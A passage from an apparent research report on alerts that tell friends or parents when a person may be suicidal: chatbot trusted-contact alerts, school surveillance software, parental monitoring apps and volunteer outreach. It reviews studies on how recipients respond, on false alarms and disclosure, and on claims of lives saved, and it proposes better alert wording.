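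On this evidence, a precision of 68% would probably be high enough for most recipients to keep responding, while 11% would not, at least if the alerts came often. But recipients may underestimate the precision, because a friend at risk may insist that nothing is wrong, whereas everyone can see when a tornado has missed the town. If a third of the 1,080 people at risk in the example denied it convincingly, only 720 of the 1,579 alerts (46%) would look correct. Alerts should therefore tell recipients that a denial does not prove the alert was false.

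Parents who get alerts about Instagram searches may face more false alarms, since Meta describes no human review of those alerts and chose a threshold that errs on the side of alerting. A parent can learn in one conversation that a child was searching for a school essay on suicide, but after several such alerts the parent may stop asking.

### How much a private alert can reveal

Most people would not want a chatbot company to tell their friends everything a complete warning contains. OpenAI's alerts leave out everything the user wrote. This protects privacy and probably makes people more willing to enrol, since they may refuse to name a contact who could read what they told the chatbot. But the recipient of a vague alert has more to find out before acting.

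The company can provide much of the missing information without revealing anything the user wrote beyond the mention of suicide. It can say when the conversation took place, that its staff have reviewed it, and whether it has contacted anyone else. It can also give much more specific instructions, because these reveal nothing more about the person at risk.

The hardest decision about an alert's details is whether to say how urgent the danger is. A recipient would act differently if told that a friend had talked about tonight rather than about a bad year. A company's reviewers could mark each alert "now" or "today" without explaining why. But reviewers who have seen only a conversation may misjudge the urgency, and a recipient who reads "today" may feel free to wait until evening. Treating every alert as urgent is safer for the person at risk, though it will cause some unnecessary alarm. Alternatively,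 users could decide at enrolment how much their contact may learn.

### A weak alert and a stronger one

The following alert is invented, but it has the features OpenAI described when it launched Trusted Contact. OpenAI's published sample is fuller and uses the word "suicide".

> Hi Sam. Maya may have recently mentioned self-harm in a way that could be concerning. You may want to check in with her. Follow this link to learn how to support someone.

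A stronger version could still leave out everything Maya wrote:

> This is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sam, in March you agreed to be Maya's trusted contact.
>
> Please call Maya now, even if you see this message late.
>
> At about 9:40 tonight, she mentioned suicide in a way that worried our staff. We may have misread it, so please ask her directly: "Are you thinking about suicide?" If she says no but you are still worried, stay in touch.
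>
> You are not responsible for keeping Maya safe, but you are the only person we have told. We have not called emergency services.
>
> If she doesn't answer, or you don't know what to say, call or text 988 for advice. If you think she is in immediate danger, call 911.

In an app or email, a large "Call Maya" button would follow the second paragraph. The table gives the reason for each change.

| Change | Evidence |
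|---|---|
| Starts with the sender and Sam's agreement in March | Alerts did best with a recognisable source first, and many New Zealanders did not know who had sent their earthquake alert |
| Puts "call Maya now" before the explanation, with a button | Guidance before hazard worked best in the START experiments, and a prominent safe choice had a large effect in the study by Felt and colleagues |
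| Replaces "self-harm" with "suicide" | People follow warnings more often when the risk is explicit |
| Gives the time, and encourages a late call | Time is one of the five standard elements, but late arrivals at an accident felt less responsible for helping |
| Admits that staff may be wrong, and suggests asking | Being able to check reduced the cry-wolf effect in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues |
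| Supplies the question to ask | Studies of asking about suicide have not detected harm, and many people do not know how to begin |
| States that nobody else knows | Bystanders helped more readily when they knew that others could not |
| Includes numbers to call for advice | Sutton includes a source of further information among the steps for writing a warning |

The stronger alert leaves out a probability, although probabilities helped in weather forecasts, because no company has published how often its alerts are correct and a recipient who read "68%" might focus on the 32% chance that the alert was wrong. The stronger alert is also more than three times as long as the weak one, though no longer than OpenAI's own sample. The START experiments suggest that the extra length is worthwhile, but Felt and colleagues note that large amounts of text can put people off reading any of it, which is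 another reason to put the instruction to call near the top.

None of this evidence shows that the stronger alert would work better on a frightened friend. A company could test this by randomly choosing which version each recipient gets and asking the next day whether they had talked to the person at risk. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who talked within an hour would take about 385 alerts of each kind. The company should also ask the people at risk how the conversation went, because an alert that frightens more friends into calling could also make those calls worse.

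## What parents, school staff and volunteers do after an alert

Some American schools were telling parents that a child might be suicidal long before chatbots did. In school screening, pupils answer a mental health questionnaire and a clinician usually interviews those whose answers suggest a risk, so the result has a firmer basis than most AI alerts. But parents still have to believe the result and get the child to an appointment, and several research teams have checked how many do.

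### From a screening result to an appointment

Madelyn Gould and colleagues followed 317 New York pupils whom a school suicide screening had identified as at risk, and published the results in *Service Use by At-Risk Youths After School-Based Suicide Screening* (2009). Before the screening, 72% had been getting no mental health care. The researchers referred about half of the pupils without care to a professional, and nearly 70% of those referred had gone within about a year. The main reason families did not seek care was that the pupil or the parents saw no need for it.

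Mathilde Husky and colleagues found a similar share after a much shorter time in *Mental health screening and follow up care in public high schools* (2011). They offered screening to about 4,500 pupils and screened the 2,488 who agreed and whose parents consented. About 20% were at risk, and most of them were not already getting mental health care. Of the pupils the team then referred, 76.3% saw a clinician at least once, which Psychiatric News (2011) says happened within 90 days. Fewer stayed in treatment, with 56% receiving what the researchers called minimally adequate treatment, such as three or more visits to one provider, according to the medical news site MDedge. These parents had agreed to the screening, so they were probably more willing to act than parents who get an alert without warning.

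About 80% of pupils referred to a service at school went, compared with 42% of those referred elsewhere. The pupils sent elsewhere may have had different problems, but an appointment at school also spares parents the work of finding a provider and taking the child there. The lower figure is probably the better guide for alerts to an adult's trusted contact, who has no school clinic to turn to.

*Who Gets Care?* (2007), a study of a school suicide prevention programme, found that more than two-thirds of the students it identified later received care at school or elsewhere. Latino students were less likely than others to use services outside school, though use of school services did not differ by ethnicity. Students with symptoms of depression were more likely to use outside services, but students who had attempted suicide in the past year were no more likely to use them than those who had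 not.

Some of these families would have sought care without the screening, and only a trial with a comparison group, such as SEYLE in European schools, can show how many. *The impact of school-based screening on service use in adolescents at risk* reports that 4.1% of at-risk pupils in SEYLE's screening schools were in professional treatment within a year, against 3.1% in the control schools, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These rates are far below the American ones partly because they count every pupil at risk, including many who were never referred. Pupils with signs of depression had about twice the odds of being in treatment, and those who injured themselves had about 2.4 times the odds, but suicidal tendencies had no detectable link with treatment.

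Another analysis of the SEYLE screening, *Twelve-month service use, suicidality and mental health problems of European adolescents*, found that 19% of suicidal pupils who completed the screening were in treatment within a year, compared with 8% of those who did not. Pupils who turned up for an interview may already have been more willing to accept care.

Parents may more readily believe in a problem they can see, such as a child who has stopped eating with the family, than in a risk that only a questionnaire or a chatbot has detected. If so, an alert should explain why the sender takes the risk seriously, as far as privacy allows. A direct call, an appointment already booked or help with the cost might each get more families to a clinician, but none of these studies compared similar families with and without such help.

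### Advice on making the home safer

Parents can help without waiting for an appointment by locking up anything dangerous. Miller, Salhi and colleagues (2020) tested whether advice from hospital staff would get parents to do this in *Changes in Firearm and Medication Storage Practices in Homes of Youths*. Four emergency departments introduced the advice at different times, so the researchers could compare families who came before and after. They surveyed 575 parents and other carers two weeks after a child's visit for a mental health or behavioural problem.

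Families who came after the change had three times the odds of improving how they stored medicines. Among the 208 gun owners, the odds of safer gun storage were twice as high after the change. But storage habits may have been changing anyway over the two years of the study. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for this, the odds for medicines were still twice as high, while the apparent benefit for guns disappeared. The estimate for guns was too uncertain to show whether the advice worked.

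Giving parents equipment as well as advice may help more than advice alone. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, a 2025 review, describes a randomised trial in which some parents received a gun lock along with the advice. A week later, they were more likely to report storing their guns safely than parents who had received only advice. The review also reports that parents tend to prefer more expensive devices, such as gun safes.

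All these results rely on what parents told researchers, and a parent who has just heard why safe storage matters may not want to admit that they did nothing. Hospital staff had also given these parents the advice about safe storage while their child was being treated. *Lethal Means Counseling for Parents of Youth Seeking Emergency Care for Suicidality* (Runyan, Becker and colleagues, 2016) describes training 16 clinicians to give it. A link in an alert would probably persuade fewer people, but it would be very easy to include.

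### How school software passes on a risk

Screening happens once, whereas many schools now use software that scans pupils' writing all year. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) cites a New York Times estimate that almost half of American schoolchildren are subject to it. Sellers include Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly and Bark. Gaggle alone covers about six million students in some 1,500 districts, according to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

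Gaggle's software scans school accounts and devices around the clock. When it finds a possible sign of self-harm, violence or bullying, it sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious. If the danger seems imminent, they phone school officials, and if nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student. OpenAI and Meta do not describe a next step for when a friend or parent fails to respond to their alerts.

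Many of Gaggle's competitors do less. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies and found that ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six reported having people review the results. Two offered to have their own staff respond to crises, and those staff could contact the police at their discretion.

During the school day, an alert usually leads to a conversation. Stateline's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes a counsellor in Delaware who was phoned because a pupil at her elementary school had searched for "how to die". It was a false alarm. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, reported receiving three or four alerts a month and told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Many of those families had not known anything was wrong.

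Alerts are harder to handle at night, when staff read them on their phones at home. Gaggle lets staff open the screenshots without a password for 72 hours so that they can respond quickly. The links used to stay open indefinitely, and as a result the Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 student documents. In Neosho, Missouri, counselling director Tracy Clements once could not reach the parents of a student who had made an alarming search, so she drove to the student's home, found signs that the danger was real, and arranged help. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, which tells her story, also reports that districts often rely on local police to check on students after hours.

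The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes two police visits that followed alerts. In Neosho, the head counsellor passed an alert about a 16-year-old girl to the police, and an officer woke her mother before dawn. They found that the girl had already begun a suicide attempt and rushed her to hospital. In Connecticut, a couple missed a phone call around midnight, and 15 minutes later three officers asked to see their daughter. The software had flagged a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of the girl's life.

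The mother in Neosho had not known that the school was monitoring her daughter's laptop. Neither her family nor the one in Connecticut had any chance to prepare. Police visited the Connecticut family because a single call went unanswered. A second phone number, or a second call a few minutes later, might have led to a conversation at home instead.

One school chatbot, Alongside, asks the student to confirm that it has understood the risk before it alerts anyone. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (2025), the chatbot says it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes, it asks about the severity, gives a helpline number and helps the student write a safety plan, while school staff receive an email and a text message. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. Asking first should prevent many false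 alarms, but a student who wants to hide the danger can delay the alert by up to a day by answering no.

### False alarms, parents and the police

Companies rarely publish how often their alerts are false, so the best figures come from records that journalists obtained from individual districts. The table draws on Bryan and Lurye and on a later Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). All four districts use Gaggle.

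| District | Alerts | Known about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 incidents in 10 months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment | Staff contacted parents at once in about half of one counsellor's cases |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Close to 1,000 in a school year, 281 of them about suicide | The district does not measure whether the software works |
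| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 over four years | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

In Lawrence, only a little over a third of the alerts were correct, even though Gaggle's reviewers had already checked them. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework, and the district later changed its settings to reduce false alarms. These figures cover nudity, violence and other concerns as well as suicide, so precision for suicide alone could be higher or lower. In the laboratory study of simulated chemical alarms, many people stopped responding when alarms were correct as rarely as in Lawrence. School staff probably keep responding because it is part of their job, but friends might not.

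Some staff see a benefit even in a false alarm. A counsellor in Vancouver said it gave her a reason to meet a student she had not met before. But The Pitch reports that in a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, 55% of LGBTQ+ students and 41% of other students said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble because the software had flagged something. The counsellor who spoke to Bryan and Lurye said students look for ways round the software, and a student who expects to get into trouble is likely to do so.

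Telling parents can cause harm. In Durham, North Carolina, most staff found Gaggle helpful during a trial that began in 2021. But an advocate told the school board that one alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family, and in 2023 the board voted to stop using Gaggle. In New Franklin, Missouri, the district's technology director was unsure about a paid version of Bark that would let parents see the alerts, because sometimes the parents were the main problem. School staff can decide what to tell a parent and when, but they lose that choice when alerts go to parents automatically, unless a reviewer can hold an alert back.

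In Polk County, about one in seven of the 500 alerts sent to the school safety programme led to an involuntary hospitalisation under a state law that allows psychiatric examinations without consent. The county has more than 100,000 students, so these may have been only the more serious alerts. The hospitalisations may have protected some students, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic rather than helpful. Nobody has published how the 72 hospitalised students fared afterwards.

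Alerts about violence can end even worse. Lurye reports that police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged her offensive joke in a chat with friends, and that she spent a night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a chance to teach her. But state law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police, so Gaggle could not control what happened once the school knew about the joke.

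Staff shortages also limit the benefit. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 study for the research organisation RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor. Keith Herman, an educational psychologist at the University of Missouri, said that schools also need thorough training in how to respond to students, and that many cannot afford it.

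### Claims of lives saved

Gaggle said it had saved 722 students who were planning or attempting suicide in the 2018–19 school year, according to THE Journal's *Online Student Monitoring Platform Prevents Suicides* (2019). Its total for 2018 to 2023 was 5,790, according to a critical article by the digital-rights group EFF. Gaggle counts every student in serious danger as a life saved, but most people who plan or even attempt suicide do not die by it.

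Gaggle's claim amounts to more than 1,100 lives saved a year, which a rough calculation shows must be a large exaggeration. The company now covers six million students. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is high for school pupils, about 600 of them would die by suicide each year. For the claim to be true, the rate without the software would have to be about twice that, even if no students died by suicide with it.

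GoGuardian's better argument is that counties using Beacon, its suicide-alert product, have lower youth suicide rates. The evidence comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (2025), a preprint that compares 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon to 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon. The difference was still significant after adjustment for population and region.

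The similar starting point makes the result harder to dismiss, but a fall of 26% is suspiciously large. Beacon can help only students whose schools use it and who type something revealing on a school account or device. If, hypothetically, half of a county's youth suicides would have been among students Beacon monitored, it would have had to prevent more than half of the suicides in that group to produce such a fall. Schools that buy such software may also have hired counsellors or started other programmes at the same time. The preprint's abstract acknowledges that the study can support only limited conclusions about cause, but The Pitch reports the 26% claim without that caution.

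The company also credits Beacon with ending student suicides in Neosho, which had about two a year before the district adopted it and none in the four years afterwards. Clements does not give it full credit, because the community had already done years of work on coping skills and sources of help. Districts also tend to act after an unusually bad period, so two a year may overstate Neosho's long-run average. If that average was one suicide every two years, four years without one would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

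The evidence from individual cases is stronger. The Neosho girl whose mother woke to a police flashlight probably got help she would not otherwise have had. But nobody knows how many cases like hers there are for each visit like the one in Connecticut. RAND researchers wrote in Time in 2024 that no one had documented how many students at risk the software misses, how schools and police respond, or whether flagged students get care.

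### Parents who monitor phones at home

The most direct evidence on ordinary people who receive AI alerts comes from MMGuardian, an app that parents install on a child's phone. It scans texts, searches and social media for signs of suicide risk and sends the parent an alert. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents, most of them within two days of an alert. Their children were 14 on average. For about a third of the parents, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk.

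About 70% of the parents saw the alert within five minutes, and 88% within an hour. Most talked to the child, and 76% of the worried parents asked directly about suicidal thoughts. By contrast, more than three-quarters of the school staff in the Georgia trial of QPR had not asked any student about suicide, although half of them had taken the course. An alert may do more than a course to get people to ask, since the parents had a specific warning about their own child.

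| What parents did after the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Asked about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the child's time alone | Nearly half |
| Locked up dangerous items or searched the home for them | About a third |
| Restricted the child's phone or other device | Nearly a third |
| Reduced time with friends | Just under 10% |

Few parents punished the child, ignored the alert or called emergency services. Between 4% and 9% reminded the child how fortunate they were or how much their parents had done for them, which could easily make a suicidal teenager feel worse. Taking away a phone may also look like punishment, and teenagers who feel punished may be less willing to confide again. Safety guidance sent with the alert could warn parents about both responses and encourage the two-thirds who did not secure the home to do so.

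Parents felt nervous and sad, and many felt responsible. Some also had trouble agreeing with the other parent. Of the 186 who shared care of their child, about a quarter reported little or no good communication with each other about the risk. An alert that goes to only one parent, as ChatGPT's does, could make these problems worse.

62% of parents thought that the alert had improved their relationship with their child, and 35% saw no effect. But about a quarter thought that it had damaged the child's trust in them. Burke and colleagues did not ask the children, who might well have been less positive, especially if they had not known how closely the app monitored them. Parents also answered too soon to know how the relationship would develop or whether the child would get better.

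The sample probably makes parents look more responsive than they are. The researchers invited only parents who felt some concern after reading the alert, and also dropped 73 who reported no concern in the main survey. MMGuardian deliberately sends alerts about ambiguous messages, including slang and comments about someone else, so many alerts cause no concern. Parents in the survey had received about 15 suicide alerts on average, and some as many as 200. These parents still opened alerts quickly, but those who had stopped paying attention were unlikely to answer a survey about their latest alert.

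These parents also had more experience with mental health problems than most. More than half had had suicidal thoughts themselves, and about two-thirds of the children were already in treatment. A parent whose child is in treatment can call the therapist about an alert. MMGuardian monitors the child's messages, so its users can often judge whether an alert is serious. ChatGPT's alerts don't include the child's words, so a parent who receives one has to ask the child.

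### China's Tree Hole volunteers

Volunteers with China's Tree Hole Action message strangers who write about suicide on microblogs but haven't told anyone they know. Yang and colleagues credited the scheme with preventing 3,629 potential suicides among the 11,716 people its volunteers messaged.

For that to be true, about 31% of everyone they messaged would have had to die without the message, which is hard to believe. If 2% would otherwise have died, which is about the rate in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, the scheme could have saved at most about 234 people. Even that would require every message to work, and 45% of the people never replied. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Strategies for Assessing Suicidal Behavior and Mental Illness*, a literature review, still lists 3,629 prevented suicides as the scheme's result, although it classes the study as qualitative.

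The volunteers' own count has no comparison group. This matters because people often write such posts when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better a few days later anyway. Comparing people who replied with people who didn't would not solve the problem, because someone willing to answer a stranger may be at lower risk from the start.

The people running the scheme could still learn a lot without leaving anyone without help. Volunteers could send each person one of two opening messages, chosen at random, to find out which gets more replies. Detecting a rise in the reply rate from 55% to 60% would take about 1,530 people per group, or roughly eight months of messages at the scheme's earlier rate. A month after the conversation, someone other than the volunteer could ask the people who replied how they were. This would give a more reliable measure of whether the conversation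 had helped.

Tree Hole's group chat may also protect against the bystander effect. Volunteers who see the same alert can tell one another who is taking the case, and less experienced ones can ask the psychologists in the group for advice. The school counsellors in Missouri could call the police, and most of the MMGuardian parents had a clinician who already knew the child. A trusted contact who gets a text at midnight usually has no such support, and so may respond less often and more slowly than these other recipients.

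School software would be the easiest of these systems to test properly. A state paying for it could introduce it to districts in random order, much as the four hospitals introduced their storage advice at different times. Researchers could then compare districts that had the software with those still waiting, using hospital and clinic records instead of the company's counts. They would learn how many students got care because of an alert, how many had an unnecessary police visit, and whether districts with more counsellors got better results from the same software.

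## What people at risk and their contacts say they want

The MMGuardian survey asked parents, but not their children, about alerts. Other researchers have asked people at risk how a chatbot should respond to them, whom they confide in and why they keep quiet. Few have asked what people would think of an alert to a friend or parent, so most of the answers are only indirect evidence about alerts.

### Six replies to someone who is suicidal

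In the most relevant survey, Varadarajan and colleagues questioned 202 people who had turned to AI for emotional support. Participants imagined that someone had told a chatbot they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. The participants then ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate.

| Possible reply | Type |
|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources at once | Resource or handoff |
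| Acknowledge what the person said, then show standard crisis resources | Resource or handoff |
| Connect the person to a human at once | Resource or handoff |
| Ask a few questions about safety and context, then suggest more tailored help | Engagement |
| Ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options | Engagement |
| Keep talking, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear | Engagement |

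The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed crisis resources. Respondents were divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Each figure would have been about 17% if they had ranked the replies at random.

Varadarajan and colleagues also calculated each person's handoff-preference score by subtracting the average rank of the three resource or handoff replies from the average rank of the three engagement replies. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score means the person preferred resources or a handoff. Scores range from −3, for someone who ranked all three resource or handoff replies last, to +3 (5 − 2), for someone who ranked them first.

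People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30 on average, which corresponds to an average rank of 2.85 for the resource and handoff replies and 4.15 for the engagement replies. Scores averaged +0.54 among people who had had any suicidal thoughts and +0.07 among those with two or more risk markers, who ranked the two types almost equally. The differences were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because only 104 participants had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

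The lower scores do not show that people at higher risk reject human help. A score near zero means that they had no overall preference, and the score counts a helpline number and a live person as the same type of reply. Some participants may have been tired of standard messages, since 81% had received generic or repetitive responses from a chatbot. Participants also judged what would be appropriate for "someone", which may differ from what they would want for themselves. None of the six replies involved alerting a friend.

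Most participants wanted a chatbot to notice when they were in a crisis, rating the importance of this 4.16 out of 5. They rated openness about the limits of privacy even higher, at 4.34. But 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would watch him if she went into hospital. A friend who received an alert could offer to stay with the husband, but could also call an ambulance, which could put her in hospital and leave him with nobody to watch him.

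### A contact chosen in advance

The people in Ursula Whiteside's focus groups were more enthusiastic about involving someone else. But Whiteside told NPR that they wanted somebody they could reach out to themselves when they were under great stress or their suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. This is different from having a company contact that person for them.

The two findings are probably compatible, since someone could want a trusted friend to know and still not want a chatbot to bring in a stranger. Varadarajan and colleagues offered an immediate connection to an unspecified human, which many participants may have taken to mean a stranger on a crisis line. Participants in Whiteside's groups were thinking of a person they had picked while calm. These participants also came from peer support groups, where people already talk about suicide, whereas many people in the survey had turned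 to AI to avoid telling anyone.

Researchers could easily test this by adding a seventh reply to the ranking, in which the chatbot warns the user and then alerts a contact the user chose earlier. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works roughly this way, and users who call their contact after the warning are doing something close to what the focus groups wanted.

### The fear of being a burden

Choosing a contact in advance helps only people who are willing to name one. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, people come to want to die partly because they feel cut off from others and partly because they believe others would be better off without them, which the theory calls perceived burdensomeness. Someone who believes this may see an alert as one more harm they are doing to a friend, while someone who only dislikes bothering a friend may still accept that the friend would want to know.

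Jennifer Lockman suggested that this belief could keep some of the people most at risk from enrolling. Not wanting to burden or worry anyone was also the most common main reason that participants in the survey gave for turning to AI. For 49% of participants, the main reason involved other people, such as fear of being judged, while for 19% it was the cost or availability of professional care. One participant expected to have to be useful to others in return for their support. However, Varadarajan and colleagues point out that their question did not measure perceived burdensomeness itself.

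Teenagers also try to protect the people close to them from worry. *Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) surveyed 154 American teenagers who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour and had kept this from at least one person close to them. Each teenager chose, from the people they had not told, the one they confided in most often, and rated possible reasons for not telling that person from 0 to 4. "I did not want to worry them" scored highest, at 3.17, compared with 2.53 for fear of judgement and 1.86 for fear of hospital.

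The 28% who had told nobody in their family or circle of friends felt closer to the person they had picked than the other teenagers surveyed did. Spears and colleagues suggest that closeness may make teenagers feel more of a burden, though they did not measure this. If they are right, teenagers may find it hardest to name the person who seems the obvious choice of contact. The survey excluded teenagers who had told everyone or had nobody to tell, so 28% is not the share of all suicidal teenagers who stay silent.

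People often overestimate how much of a burden they would be if they asked for help. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley, in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good the helpers would feel. Because the experiments did not involve suicidal crises, a chatbot should not promise that a friend will react well, but it could encourage the user to ask. Companies could also let the friend offer help first, so that the person at risk only has to accept it.

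### Whether people would hide their thoughts

People may say less if they know an alert could follow. The closest evidence comes from a study that did not involve chatbots. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked adults with recent suicidal thoughts to rate those thoughts on their phones three times a day for 30 days. Participants knew that the research team would call them if they gave a high rating.

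In one study, 81 people later recalled having suicidal thoughts while answering a survey. Of these, 59% said they had hidden the thoughts or rated them too low at least once, and 32% said they had done so repeatedly. Among those who had considered doing this, 70% to 80% had not wanted the researchers to contact them, and about half had feared a visit from the emergency services. The researchers had explained that survey answers alone would not lead to such a visit, and none of their 78 completed calls led to one.

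The study had no comparison group that could answer without risking a call, so it is unclear how many people would have hidden their thoughts anyway. A call from a researcher also differs from a call from a chosen friend. Still, the study shows that explaining the rules clearly does not remove the fear. When Knorr and Ammerman later asked what would have made honest reporting more comfortable, 43 people gave a usable answer. More than half wanted the researchers to drop certain safety measures, such as the calls, or make them optional. Six wanted more detail about the procedures, and three said that knowing someone would check on them had helped.

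Younger adults were more likely to have hidden their thoughts. The study included nobody under 18, but other research suggests that teenagers have similar worries. For *Non-disclosing youth*, McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Spears and colleagues report that 39% had never told the professional about those thoughts, and that fear of parents finding out was a common barrier in this and similar research. In interviews for *Principles of practice for a whole school approach to self-harm*, young people said that not knowing when a school would involve parents made them anxious and could stop them from speaking up.

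These studies give good reason to expect that alerts will silence some teenagers, but they cannot show how many. A simple model shows how many it would take to cancel the benefit. Suppose that, of the people at risk who speak openly to a chatbot, a share *r* get support from someone because the chatbot encourages them to, and an alert would get support for a further share *a*. If a share *h* stop speaking openly because of the alerts and get no support at all, alerts do more good than harm as long as

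*h* < *a* ÷ (*r* + *a*)

If *r* is 20% and *a* is 15%, alerts do more good than harm unless more than 43% of people go silent. If *a* is only 5%, the limit is 20%. This suggests that alerts that rarely lead to help could easily do more harm than good. However, the values of *r* and *a* are invented, and the model treats everyone alike, although those who go silent may be at the highest risk.

A company could measure how much alerts discourage users from talking about suicide by introducing them to randomly chosen groups at different times and clearly telling each group when they begin. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have explicitly suicidal conversations in a given week. At that rate, detecting a fall of one-tenth in such conversations would take about a million users per group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

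### Parents and friends who make things worse

Some young people think telling their parents could do harm. In the school study, one said it could have "giant repercussions" and make things much worse, depending on the family. Another expected some parents to deny that their child could be self-harming. Staff found it hardest to talk to students who did not want their parents to know, because school policy required staff to act when a student's safety was at risk.

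Adults describe hurtful reactions too. *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people* is based on interviews with people who had experienced depression, alcohol misuse and suicidal crises. One recalled collapsing outside their home while their brother and two sisters looked on and laughed. Participants generally felt they had gained little from turning to family and friends, which made them reluctant to seek help again.

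A bad response to an alert could plausibly discourage someone from seeking help later, but there is little direct evidence. *What happens when you tell someone you self-injure?* followed young people for two years. The researchers expected the reactions of family and friends to affect later help-seeking, but did not measure those reactions. Most other evidence comes from people's recollections, and someone who is still struggling may remember a bad reaction more vividly.

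Stigma may affect whom people turn to for help. *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*, a review, found that stigma usually discouraged people from seeking help. But in one of the studies it covered, stigma made people less likely to turn to friends and family and more likely to turn to professionals. For people like these, a relative may be the wrong person to alert.

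Studies of disclosure also generally cover whom people chose to tell. After an alert, the friend knows even though the person didn't tell them, and the person may feel more as if they had been caught. The friend could give the person back some control by asking what they want to talk about and who else they want told.

Adults can avoid naming a hostile relative as their trusted contact, but ChatGPT offers teenagers only a linked parent. In the survey by Spears and colleagues, 35% of teenagers picked a relative other than a parent, such as a sibling, aunt or grandparent, as the person they shared most with but had not told. Some of these relatives would be too young for the role. But if teenagers could name a second adult, perhaps with a parent's advance agreement, they would have an alternative when the parent is part of the problem.

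### What recipients expect and fear

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed American parents and specialists in developmental psychology after showing them real conversations between young people and Character.ai chatbots. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide as high risk, while specialists looked for patterns such as repeated references to self-harm. Specialists mostly wanted to alert others only in a crisis, but parents wanted notifications about many more subjects, including drugs and bullying, along with summaries and advice on how to talk about what had happened.

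The main study had only eight parents and 13 specialists, and Yu and colleagues counted parents who were also specialists as specialists. So the disagreement may be due more to training than to having children. A parent thinking about one conversation would understandably want to hear about any mention of suicide, but might feel differently after many false alarms.

In AFSP's *National Poll on Perceptions of Mental Health and Suicide Prevention* (2024), 93% of 4,394 American adults said they would do something if they were worried about someone's mental health. But 71% said that something would stop them from talking about suicide, including 27% who would not know the right words. At least 64% therefore gave both answers. These people would be willing recipients of an alert, and a sample question in it could help them.

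Some people who receive an alert would have to do much more than make one phone call. *Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour* (Marshall, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 interview and survey studies of people supporting someone suicidal. Many lost sleep and watched the person constantly, and one described being on "red alert 24 hours a day". Parents felt especially guilty for not having prevented the crisis. Some people were greatly relieved when professionals took over part of the responsibility. Others could not get that help, and one was told everywhere that the waiting list was six months.

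These caregivers were mostly looking after someone who had attempted suicide or gone into hospital, so a friend who receives an alert about a single conversation will usually have less to do. But the alert could be the start of the same role. *A Systematic Review of the Experiences and Support Needs of Informal Caregivers* describes how hard it is to manage someone's risk without damaging the relationship. Checking on a friend every few hours may keep them safer for a night, but it may also lead them to avoid the person checking.

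In *Predictors of Caregiver Burden Among Carers of Suicide Attempt Survivors*, Maple, Wayland and colleagues (2021) surveyed 435 people and found a heavier burden among those who were closer to the person who attempted suicide and had been in more frequent contact before the attempt. People at risk therefore have some reason to worry about the effect on a friend. The best response is to reduce the burden, for example by letting a contact agree to make the first call without promising months of care, and by giving them a counsellor to talk to.

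### Why stated wishes are a poor guide

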